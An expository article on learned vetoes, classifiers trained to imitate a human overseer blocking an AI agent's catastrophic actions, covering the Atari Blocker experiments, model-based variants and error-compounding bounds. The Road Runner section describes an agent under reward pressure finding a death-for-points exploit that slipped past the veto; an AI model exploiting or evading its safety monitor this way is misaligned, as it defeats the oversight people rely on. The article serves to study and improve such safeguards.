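# Compounding errors in models that imitate a human overseer's vetoes

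## Training a model to imitate a human's vetoes

A learned veto is a model that checks each action an AI agent proposes and either allows it or blocks it before it takes effect. To build one, engineers first have a person, the overseer, watch the agent and block any action that looks dangerous, while software records each decision. They then train a classifier on these records to make the same decisions, and it replaces the overseer.

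The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out that an agent without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. They proposed having a human veto such actions early in training, then replacing the human with a classifier trained to imitate those vetoes. They called the classifier the Blocker and tested it on Atari games. Similar arrangements now exist outside games, for instance in the automatic reviewers that approve or refuse coding agents' commands.

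The veto is only for catastrophes, which Saunders and colleagues define as actions the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Similarly, a driving instructor might let a learner drive too slowly but grab the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

### One step of the loop

A state, written s, is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a road. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one game or one drive, and the horizon T is the number of steps in it. Each step goes as follows.

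1. The agent observes the state s, and its policy proposes an action a.
2. Before a reaches the environment, the overseer looks at both and returns a verdict V(s,a), which is 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow".
3. If the verdict is 0, the action goes ahead. If it is 1, a safe action a* goes to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward.
4. The environment moves to a new state, and the loop starts again.

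*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of the Atari work, illustrates the loop with a small grid containing a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. In cell 34, the agent proposes to move down to cell 33, which is harmless, and the human allows it. In cell 33, it proposes to move right, into lava. The human blocks the move, and the agent stays where it is but receives a reward of −200 or worse, as if it had fallen in. The agent can't observe that a human intervened, so the block looks like part of the environment. After that, it is less likely to try the move again.

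The veto acts only on what passes between the agent and its environment, so it can be used without knowing how the agent works internally. Saunders and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a veto model trained while overseeing one agent can be used to oversee a quite different one.

Choosing the safe action a* could be a learning problem of its own, but in the experiments the model had to learn only the yes-or-no verdict. For some games a person fixed the replacement action in advance, and for another the agent had to choose again after a block. This approach works for dangers that a different action can still avert at the last moment, which the paper calls "locally avoidable". A veto one step before a crash cannot prevent it if the fatal error came hundreds of steps earlier.

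### From recorded decisions to a classifier

Overseeing an agent throughout its training can take too long for a human to do in practice. In one experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the human took an average of 0.8 seconds to process each observation, and agents of that period could need 100 million frames to explore a hard game. At that rate, the human would have to work for about two and a half years without a break. The paper gives a more cautious estimate of at least a year for a single agent learning a single game.

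People are also bad at watching for rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight decades of research on the problem, which began when the British military wanted to know why airborne radar operators were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Some later studies in the review attribute much of this decline to a shift in the observers' criterion, meaning that they come to want more evidence before they report anything. An overseer whose criterion shifts in this way allows actions they would have blocked an hour earlier.

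The overseer works for a limited period, and the record of that period becomes training data. Each entry contains a state s, a proposed action a and the overseer's verdict V(s,a). A supervised learning algorithm fits a model, the learned veto V̂, to these entries. When V̂ does well on entries held out of training, it replaces the human in the loop and runs at full speed.

This is a case of behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on a fixed record of an expert's decisions. The model learns to imitate the overseer's behaviour, including any lapses. V stands for what the overseer decides, which may differ from what is in fact dangerous, and an "allow" from a tired overseer is recorded the same way as a considered one.

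The error rate of the learned veto, written ε, is the probability that it disagrees with the overseer at a single step:

ε = Pr[ V̂(s,a) ≠ V(s,a) ], with (s,a) drawn from the training distribution.

The training distribution is the mix of situations that came up while the human was watching. The definition covers no others.

### Misses and false alarms

V̂ can disagree with the overseer by allowing an action the overseer would have blocked (a miss) or by blocking one the overseer would have allowed (a false alarm). A miss may kill someone or destroy a database, while a false alarm usually wastes some time, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The engineers control this trade by picking a threshold. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, higher for situations that resemble the ones the overseer blocked, and V̂ blocks every action whose score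 exceeds the threshold.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a test set contains 10,000 proposed actions, of which the overseer would block 100 and allow 9,900.

| Threshold | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 60 | 0.63% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 150 | 1.51% |
| Never block | 100 | 0 | 1.00% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 removes 14 of the 15 misses but adds 140 false alarms, which makes ε six times larger. The most protective setting in the table has a higher ε than no veto at all, because dangerous actions are rare and ε counts both kinds of error equally. A low ε is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the miss rate is reported too.

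Saunders and colleagues wanted no misses. Their method is to start with a very low threshold, accept many false alarms, and raise the threshold gradually until the agent can learn its task. False alarms must be limited because a veto that blocks every action is safe but prevents the agent from doing anything useful. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier or better data.

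The threshold also depends on the record, because engineers choose it by looking at the scores of dangerous actions that the overseer happened to see. A dangerous action of an unfamiliar kind may score close to zero, and then no workable threshold will catch it.

### Covariate shift and its two causes

Statisticians call the underlying problem covariate shift, which means that the inputs a model meets in use differ from those in its training data, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes models trained on health data from 90,000 people to predict who smokes. Models trained on a younger group did worse on older people than models trained on older people. Collecting more young volunteers would not have fixed this. Giving extra weight to the oldest people in the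 sample sometimes helps, but weighting can't make up for a group that is missing entirely, such as women in a dataset that contains only men.

With a learned veto, the system causes its own distribution shift. Let d(π, V) be the distribution of situations that arise when an agent with policy π acts under the human's veto V. The training record is a sample from d(π, V). In use, the situations come from d(π′, V̂), where π′ is the agent's policy by then and V̂ is the learned veto. Both the policy and the veto have changed, and each change moves the system away from the training data.

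If an overseer blocks every move a robot makes onto the top step of a staircase, the record will contain many views of the robot near the stairs and none of the robot on them. If V̂ then misses one such move, the robot ends up on the top step, where V̂ has no examples to go by and is more likely to miss again than it was the first time. The more reliably the human blocks these moves, the fewer examples the record contains of what happens after them. A false alarm can also lead to situations missing from the record, because the replacement action takes the robot somewhere it would not have gone under the human.

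This loop has long been known in imitation learning, which trains models to choose actions by copying an expert. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from a human driver. Drivers who are braking mostly keep braking, so the model learns to rely on the previous action, which predicts the next one almost perfectly. If the model then brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it has just braked, and the car stays stuck. Low error on held-out data means low error in use in ordinary supervised learning, but not necessarily here, because the held-out data come from the expert's driving and the model has to cope with the results of its own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes the same mechanism, in which errors can grow with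 the square of the number of steps.

Those results concern models that choose actions, but they also apply to a veto, which only allows or blocks an action. The agent, the veto and the replacement rule together form a single policy, which executes a if the veto allows it and a* otherwise. If V̂ replaces V while the agent and the replacement rule stay fixed, the executed action can differ only at steps where the two vetoes disagree, which are a fraction ε of steps on the training distribution. The "expert" that the system imitates is the agent under human supervision.

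The other cause is that reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy π, even when the veto makes no mistakes. Penalties teach the agent to avoid actions that the overseer used to block, and as the agent improves, it reaches parts of the task that it never reached as a beginner. Saunders and colleagues note that for this reason the veto's job is not a standard classification task. They add that using a veto with a different agent also causes a distribution shift, which is a drawback of the modularity they value.

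### Imitating the gate or imitating the action

A model could learn two things from a person who supervises a machine. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study of people correcting robots, separates them into a gating function, which describes when the human steps in, and a human policy, which describes what the human then does. A model that learns vetoes imitates the gating function, while most work in robotics imitates what the human does.

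The driving experiment in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) is typical. A human driver takes the wheel when the car gets into trouble, steers it back to safety and hands over again. Only the steering during these recoveries is added to the training set, which is used to produce a better driver. The long stretches in which the human was content not to intervene are left out. Training a learned veto requires those stretches, because they supply the "allow" examples. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) argues that leaving them out wastes information in robotics too, because a person who chooses not to step in is indicating that the robot's actions are good enough. Its model of that choice also accounts for effort, so the harder it is to intervene, the larger the fault a person lets pass. That should apply to vetoes as well, so "allow" can mean that the human saw a fault but didn't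 think it was worth the effort of a veto.

Some robotics methods learn when to call for human intervention. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a model to estimate whether a human would intervene, so that the person no longer has to watch all the time. The model's output is a request for help, which a human answers. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) find that the person still supplies the correction, whether the person or the machine decides when it is needed. By contrast, a learned veto operates with no human on call, so if the model fails to block an action the human would have vetoed, the action is carried out.

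Imitating only the decision to step in has some advantages. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often worse than a well-trained robot's actions. Poor corrections hurt a model that copies them much more than one that copies only the decision to step in. In the Atari work, the overseer didn't need to be good at the games, but did have to see a catastrophe coming and identify an action that would avert it.

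The labels are also cleaner, because a veto applies only to the proposed action, provided the overseer sees each action before it happens. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider this unrealistic for robots, where the human usually has to guess what the machine is about to do. This makes the timing of the recorded interventions imprecise. *ValueFormer* (2026), which uses logged human takeovers to train a failure detector for robots, starts each failure label 1.5 seconds before the takeover because operators react late. It leaves the preceding 3.5 seconds out of that part of the training as ambiguous.

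Writing the verdict as V(s,a) assumes that the overseer judges only the present state and the proposed action. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a similar assumption on eight people supervising a simulated robot arm, and it failed. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in, but they stepped in after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while. Those participants were helping a robot finish a task, and someone guarding against a catastrophe may well react more to the current action. But if an overseer's patience affects the verdicts at all, the state s that the classifier receives has to include some recent history, or entries that look identical will carry opposite labels.

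## The Atari experiment with a learned veto

Saunders and colleagues tested the learned veto on three Atari games as part of a scheme they called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL). An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so they had to define what would count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
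| Pong | The agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots the barriers that protect it | The same move without the shot | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, it died 0.005 times per frame. The Blocker cut that rate by a factor of 50, to one death in every 10,000 frames, which still adds up to about 1,000 deaths over ten million frames of training.

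All three catastrophes are locally avoidable. In Pong, for example, the agent can keep the paddle out of the forbidden zone by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point often can't be avoided that late, so it would have been a much harder catastrophe to prevent.

### From human to Blocker

Two of the authors, Saunders and Sastry, acted as overseers. They slowed the game down, watched a new agent for about 4.5 hours and blocked its catastrophic actions. Then they paused the game and trained the Blocker, a convolutional neural network (a kind of model suited to images). Its input was the game screen, shrunk to 105 by 80 pixels, and the proposed action. The network was small, with the Pong version having two convolutional layers of four filters each, followed by two hidden layers of ten units. They set its threshold aiming for no misses. The Blocker then took over, and the game ran at normal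 speed for 12 to 24 hours without a human.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. Once the overseers had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the data contained no attempts to shoot them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that getting enough examples would have taken 70 hours of labelling, so they took the extra step of starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. The vetoes had narrowed the range of situations in the data, and the overseers could correct this only because they knew which ones were missing.

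### How much the successes show

A Blocker could achieve zero catastrophes in Pong without being perfectly reliable. Once the agent had mastered the game, it proposed a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 frames, so the Blocker had to stop only about 100 in ten million frames. If its errors were independent, a Blocker that missed 1% of catastrophic actions would have a 37% chance of stopping all 100.

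The same Blocker also passed a harder test, on agents it had not learned from. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on a modified Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone, then had the Blocker oversee it. The Blocker stopped every attempt. It also stopped every attempt by agents with other network designs and by one with a different learning algorithm, and all of them still mastered Pong. This probably worked because the right verdict in Pong depends on little more than the paddle's height and the direction of the proposed move. A new agent changes how often each combination comes up but can't produce a new kind of catastrophe.

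The experiment also tested whether penalties could prevent catastrophes without a veto. A human blocked the agent's catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards the agent only received a penalty for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. But the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games.

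To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still proposed catastrophic actions. The rate was 0.012 per episode in normal training. It rose to 0.079 when they made the agent always take its preferred action instead of choosing partly at random. When they switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.003 with random choice and to zero without it. They concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids a danger stops seeing examples of it, and further training eventually erases what it learned about that danger. In the agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten.

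The veto therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning. Each time the agent forgets, it proposes catastrophic actions again, and the Blocker may miss one.

### The Road Runner failure

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the second level, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that agents tend to find this trick, called the Score Exploit. An ideal Blocker would have made it impossible.

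An early version of the Blocker seemed to manage this. Deaths were rare for most of the run, apart from a few spikes. But after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent without oversight. In videos, the agent moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker still prevented the usual form of the exploit but missed this one.

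The Blocker also failed during the earlier spikes, but the agent's score fell during them, so it had no incentive to keep dying in those ways. Dying in the corner raised its score, so reinforcement learning made that behaviour more frequent. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as randomly searching for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An agent can exploit a veto in this way without representing the veto.

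Saunders and colleagues presumed that the network failed in the corner because the corner looks unlike other positions in the game, which would make the failure a case of covariate shift. Their repair suggests that mislabeled training frames also contributed. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames they had used for training, then retrained the network. They do not report adding any new frames. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

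Correcting the labels on familiar states helped, so unfamiliar states can't have been the whole problem. Bad labels must have contributed too, plausibly in two ways. If some frames show the coyote about to strike but are labeled "allow", the network learns a weaker link between the coyote and danger, and a weak link is more likely to fail in an unusual part of the screen. Such labels also distort the choice of threshold, because when the network correctly blocks one of these frames, the block counts as a false alarm and gives the engineers a reason to raise the threshold.

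This result comes from one repair in one game, and Saunders and colleagues don't report how many labels were wrong or which ones. Agents find exploits partly by chance, so the second agent may not have come across the corner. Still, a twentyfold drop is large, and the repair took very little effort.

Twenty minutes for 20,000 frames is 0.06 seconds per frame, too little to inspect each one. According to the appendix, the group cleaned its labels by replaying episodes and looking for frames where the Blocker's output differed from the human's label. This is an easy check to make before collecting more data. It works best on occasional mistakes, because if the overseer makes the same mistake consistently, the network will learn it and its output will match the wrong label.

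### What the labels cost

*Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (Evans, 2017), a set of slides that outlined the scheme before the experiment, listed "efficiency, robust generalization" as two problems with it. The failure in Road Runner was one of generalisation. On efficiency, Saunders and colleagues derived a formula for how long a human must watch.

Let C be that time, t_human the average time to process one observation, and N_all the number of observations in the training set. Then

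C = t_human × N_all.

Most observations are safe, but the Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, N_cat. Let ρ be the number of observations the human sees for each catastrophic one, so that N_all = ρ × N_cat. Substituting this gives

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. The human's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

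The new agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone after about 200,000 frames, and ρ then rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent already this careful, perhaps because it had trained in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks.

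The rule to be learned is equally simple in both cases. Training the veto takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the human has to watch more safe behaviour to see each dangerous action. Engineers working on robots and self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) calls it the "curse of rarity": the safer a system has to be, the less information its data contain about the events that matter.

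This also undermines an obvious remedy for covariate shift. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. But by then the agent rarely attempts catastrophic actions, and based on the Pong figures, each new catastrophic example takes about 600 times as much human time to collect as it did at the start.

Engineers can reduce ρ by using a reckless agent that runs into danger often, as the beginner in Pong did. But the veto is then trained on a beginner's mistakes and has to catch an expert's. Another option is not to wait for the agent to run into danger. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* reports a method that learned to detect unsafe states without visiting them, in tests with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game.

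N_cat is harder to estimate. It was 120 in Pong because the catastrophe was simple, but nobody knows in advance how many examples a varied set of dangers will need. In Road Runner, the researchers discovered only after the agent had died that the training set was too small.

Where the scheme works, it can still save considerable human time. Saunders and colleagues published a shorter account in 2018 that covers Pong and Space Invaders but not Road Runner. In it, they report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and they estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same rate of 10,000 frames an hour, it would have taken 500 hours, so their estimate is right only if one label covers four frames. On either figure, the Blocker saved more than 95% of the supervision time.

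In all three games, the catastrophes can happen at the start. Watching until the Road Runner agent reached the second level would have increased the overseers' labour by orders of magnitude. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), an interview about the experiment, Saunders said that a full handover may be impossible in many domains. If an agent meets some kinds of situation only late in training, the human must either watch throughout or return when something new comes up. Some recent systems never hand over completely. For example, *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a model to decide when and how to correct a robot, but still lets a human take over as a fallback.

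### Adding a model of the environment

Two later systems tried to improve on HIRL by also learning a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. A planner can use such a model to compare actions before taking any.

The first comes from *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019), which used two small grid worlds, one with squares of fire and one, called Island Navigation, with water around the edges. A person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps, and a learned veto then took over. For the first 200 episodes, the system explored at random and then with a planner. A model-free agent, which learns from rewards without predicting what its actions will do, then started from the planner's successful runs and trained for another 1,000 episodes. The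 table shows how many catastrophes occurred under each arrangement.

| | Grid with fire | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent, no veto | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free agent, learned veto | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent, no veto | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent, learned veto | 7 | 22 |

The hybrid agent with the veto worked best, but much of the gain came from the agent. Even without the veto, it caused fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent did with one. This roughly matches what Prakash and colleagues expected, which was that an agent that quickly learns to avoid danger is safer even when the veto fails.

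Prakash and colleagues also compared vetoes trained on data from model-based and model-free agents. With 500, 750, 1,000 and 2,000 labelled steps, the veto trained on model-based data caught 100%, 92%, 100% and 100% of the unsafe actions in a held-out test set. The one trained on model-free data caught 98%, 100%, 96% and 100%. These figures average 98% for the model-based veto and 98.5% for the model-free one, although Prakash and colleagues write that the model-based veto caught more on average. The model-based veto's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy and precision figures imply that, after 1,000 labelled steps, it wrongly blocked about 21% of safe actions, compared with about 39% for the model-free veto. They think model-based exploration is more random and so produces more varied data.

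In Island Navigation, the veto trained on 1,000 steps missed nothing in the held-out data, but it did miss actions in use. Prakash and colleagues used vetoes trained on 1,000 steps for their safety comparison, and the table shows that the hybrid agent still ended up in the water 22 times, even in a tiny world with four possible moves.

### Looking ahead for catastrophes

Prakash and colleagues used the dynamics model to choose better actions, but their veto still evaluated one step at a time. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) put the dynamics model inside the veto. They designed their system, MBHI, for catastrophes that no action can avert at the last moment. Before each action, MBHI runs the following check.

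1. Starting from the current state, the system predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the agent follows its present policy. It does this with four dynamics models, each trained separately.
2. Four versions of the Blocker, also trained separately, score every predicted step for danger.
3. The system averages the scores at each step and takes the highest average.
4. If that number exceeds a threshold, a planner chooses a safer action to replace the one the agent proposed.

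A simulated puck that must not enter a forbidden area shows why looking ahead helps. In one version of the task, the puck can stop within a single step, so a veto at the last moment is enough. In the other, its top speed is 0.025 units per step, but it can change speed by only 0.002 per step. From top speed, it needs about 12 steps and roughly 0.16 units to stop, so a veto one step before it enters the forbidden area comes too late. MBHI looks ten steps ahead in this version. A puck at full speed covers 0.25 units in that time, so the check can detect the danger while the puck still has room to stop.

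Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of HIRL that had the same Blocker and planner but no look-ahead. HIRL succeeded with the puck that could stop at once but failed on the other four tasks, which involved the slow-braking puck, a robot arm and a four-legged walker. MBHI had almost no catastrophes in the two puck tasks and fewer than HIRL in the other tasks.

Look-ahead also makes labelling easier. The overseers only had to mark the obstacle as unsafe, not work out which earlier moves would lead to it. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the walker. Xu and colleagues also deliberately reduced ρ by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle and by hiding the penalties for hitting it, so that the agent kept hitting it. That is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real robot near people.

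The number of look-ahead steps has to suit the task, and Xu and colleagues set it by hand, at between one and ten. If it is too small, the system fails in the same way as HIRL. The system also averages the ensemble's scores, so disagreement within the ensemble does not lead to a block by itself, although it can be a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

The dynamics model can also be wrong about unfamiliar states. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give the example of a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain forbidden region. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place. A veto that relies on such a prediction will allow the action. To address this, they treat strong disagreement among an ensemble of predictors as a danger in itself.

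One test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of trials without a safety filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and in 20% with one that took it into account. The last filter was more cautious. It overrode about 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the other filter, and the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. These filters learned from recorded failures rather than from a human's vetoes, but they have the same two kinds of error.

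Methods for setting the threshold have become more systematic since the Atari work, where the overseers adjusted it by hand. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used a statistical procedure to set the threshold so that a filter would miss about 2% of dangerous actions. They compared three filters that guided a ball through a maze containing a movable block. All three met the target, but they refused between 16% and 32% of safe actions.

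One filter used a compressed camera image that left out the block. It missed 15% of the dangerous actions caused by the block, but its overall miss rate was still only about 2% because most dangerous actions involved the walls. The 2% guarantee holds only if the dangerous actions encountered in use resemble those in the calibration data, which came from a ball moving at random. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work.

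## How veto errors grow outside the training data

An error rate measured in one set of situations doesn't guarantee anything about the error rate in another set unless something limits how much the two sets differ. Researchers in imitation learning have worked out what that limit must be and how much damage a single error can do over an episode. Their results also apply to a learned veto if the agent and the veto are treated as a single policy.

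### Agent and veto as one policy

For a fixed agent, we can define a situation as a pair x = (s,a) that includes the agent's proposed action a. The "expert" is the agent under human supervision. As long as the human and the learned veto use the same replacement rule, the combined system departs from this expert only where V̂ disagrees with V.

The papers that prove the bounds below do not discuss learned vetoes, so applying their theorems to vetoes is an inference. There is a precedent in driving: *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) treats a learning agent and the guardian that takes over from it as one mixed policy, and derives an upper limit on that policy's chance of failure from how often the guardian acts unsafely.

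All of these bounds are relative to the human-supervised system, which may itself perform poorly. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) gives the example of a driving teacher who always stays behind the car in front. An agent that shares control with this teacher never overtakes.

### The quadratic bound

Let every step have a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a step spent in a catastrophic state. Write J(π, V) for the expected total cost of an episode of T steps when agent π runs under veto V. The basic result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. For a veto it becomes

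J(π, V̂) ≤ J(π, V) + T²ε.

The error rate ε is measured while the human was in charge. We can see where the square comes from by imagining the two systems running side by side, with the same starting state and the same random outcomes.

1. While the verdicts agree, the two runs are identical. The first disagreement therefore occurs in a situation that the human-supervised run reaches too.
2. Let ε_t be the error rate at step t under human supervision. The probability that the first disagreement falls at step t is at most ε_t.
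3. After that, the argument assumes the worst, which is that the learned system pays a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps and the supervised one pays nothing.
4. The expected extra cost is then at most the sum of ε_t × (T − t + 1) over all steps. No bracket exceeds T, and the ε_t add up to Tε, so the sum is at most T²ε.

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that mistake can spoil. If errors are equally likely at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound.

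A system can actually do this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using its own last output as input. With an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes can reach

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2,

which grows as T²ε when ε is small. The formula describes a sequence in which one mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. A veto behaves similarly if a single miss takes the agent somewhere it can't return from, or somewhere the veto no longer works.

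A policy with error rate ε can lose this much, but a learner need not end up with such a policy. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that behaviour cloning makes no errors on Ross and Bagnell's example after one demonstration. They then construct harder problems on which every learner given N episodes loses at least about |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states. In a state absent from those episodes, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where any action would lead. This lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert throughout the N episodes, so more queries do not always remove the T² factor.

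### Recoverability

Mistakes often don't ruin the rest of the episode, though the quadratic proof assumes they do. If a robot steps too close to a staircase and the overseer can still make it back away, the robot loses only a few time steps.

Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u. For a veto, u is the most that one wrong verdict can add to the expected total cost if the human makes every decision from the next step on. Formally, let K_t(x, v) be the expected cost from step t onward when verdict v applies in situation x and the human decides everything afterwards. Then

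u = max [ K_t(x, V̂(x)) − K_t(x, V(x)) ],

where the maximum is over all steps t and all situations x that the system reaches under the learned veto. A small u means that mistakes are easy to recover from.

The second bound also needs a different error rate. Let ε_use be the rate at which V̂ disagrees with the human in the situations that V̂ itself leads to, d(π, V̂). Then

J(π, V̂) ≤ J(π, V) + uTε_use.

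The proof replaces the human with the learned veto V̂ one step at a time. Let J_k be the expected cost when V̂ decides the first k steps and the human decides the rest, so that J_0 is the cost under the human and J_T the cost under V̂. The systems with costs J_(k−1) and J_k both use V̂ before step k and the human after it, so they differ only in who decides step k. If V̂ agrees with the human there, the costs are equal, and if it disagrees, they differ by at most u. So J_k − J_(k−1) is at most u times the error rate at step k. Summing these differences from k = 1 to k = T gives J_T − J_0 ≤ uTε_use.

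When cost measures disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant that does not depend on T. But u is a maximum, so one possible irreversible mistake is enough to raise it to nearly T, and then the second bound is no better than the first. Vetoes are meant to stop the kinds of actions that are likely to make u large.

The proof bounds the effect of each wrong verdict separately, so misses and false alarms can have different values of u. The extra cost is then at most T × (u_miss × ε_miss + u_false × ε_false), with both error rates measured in use. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, a miss adds at most 200 steps of cost, and a false alarm adds at most 0.1. In the earlier table, a threshold of 0.5 produced 15 misses and 10 false alarms per 10,000 actions, which gives a limit of about 300 steps. A threshold of 0.01 produced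 1 miss and 150 false alarms, which gives a limit of 21.5. The lower threshold therefore has about six times the overall error rate but less than a tenth of the maximum extra cost.

### What one miss in 100,000 steps costs

Consider a veto that misses once in 100,000 steps, so ε = 0.00001, and raises no false alarms. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

If one miss spoils all later steps, about 1% of episodes go wrong. On average the miss comes halfway through and leaves 500 bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about 5 per episode. Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.97. The quadratic bound is 10, because the last step of its derivation rounds up. If the system instead recovers at once, so that u = 1, and the veto is as accurate in use as on the record, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, about 500 times smaller.

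Much depends on whether the veto stays equally accurate. If it fails at every step after its first miss, its error rate in use is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, and the linear bound gives 5 bad steps even with u = 1. The linear bound is therefore useful only if ε_use is known, and measuring ε_use requires human verdicts on situations that the learned veto has led to. The DAgger algorithm is based on collecting these verdicts.

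For some harms, the number of bad steps is the wrong thing to count. If a miss kills someone, it hardly matters how the veto performs for the rest of the episode. What matters is the chance of at least one miss. If misses are independent, this is

1 − (1 − ε)^(TN)

over N episodes. For the veto above, it is about 1% in a single episode, 63% over 100 episodes and 99.995% over 1,000.

Neither recoverability nor the choice between T and T² changes these figures. For a fixed agent, covariate shift does not affect the first error, because the two runs are identical until it happens. Keeping the chance of any miss below 1% over 1,000 episodes would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that a veto achieved that rate, testers would need about 300 million independent test situations without an error. At 0.8 seconds per observation, as in the Pong experiment,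 a human would need seven and a half years to label them.

Misses may also come in clusters, which lowers the chance that an episode contains any. If they always came in tens, only 0.1% of episodes would contain a miss, and the chance of at least one over 1,000 episodes would be 63%. False alarms raise the risk, because one may take the agent into an unfamiliar situation where the veto then misses something. With false alarms on 1.5% of steps, almost every episode of 1,000 steps contains one. The low miss rate on the recorded data then protects the system only if the replacement action keeps the agent in familiar situations. Methods with guarantees against irreversible harm have to deal with the first miss directly, for example by asking for help before acting.

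### Three regimes of covariate shift

The linear bound needs an error rate from use, while engineers normally have one from the record. Spencer and colleagues connect the two through the density ratio, written C. (It has nothing to do with the C that stood for human time in the Atari formula.) It is the largest factor by which any situation is more frequent in use than in the training data:

C = max over x of d(π, V̂)(x) / d(π, V)(x), taken at each step of the episode.

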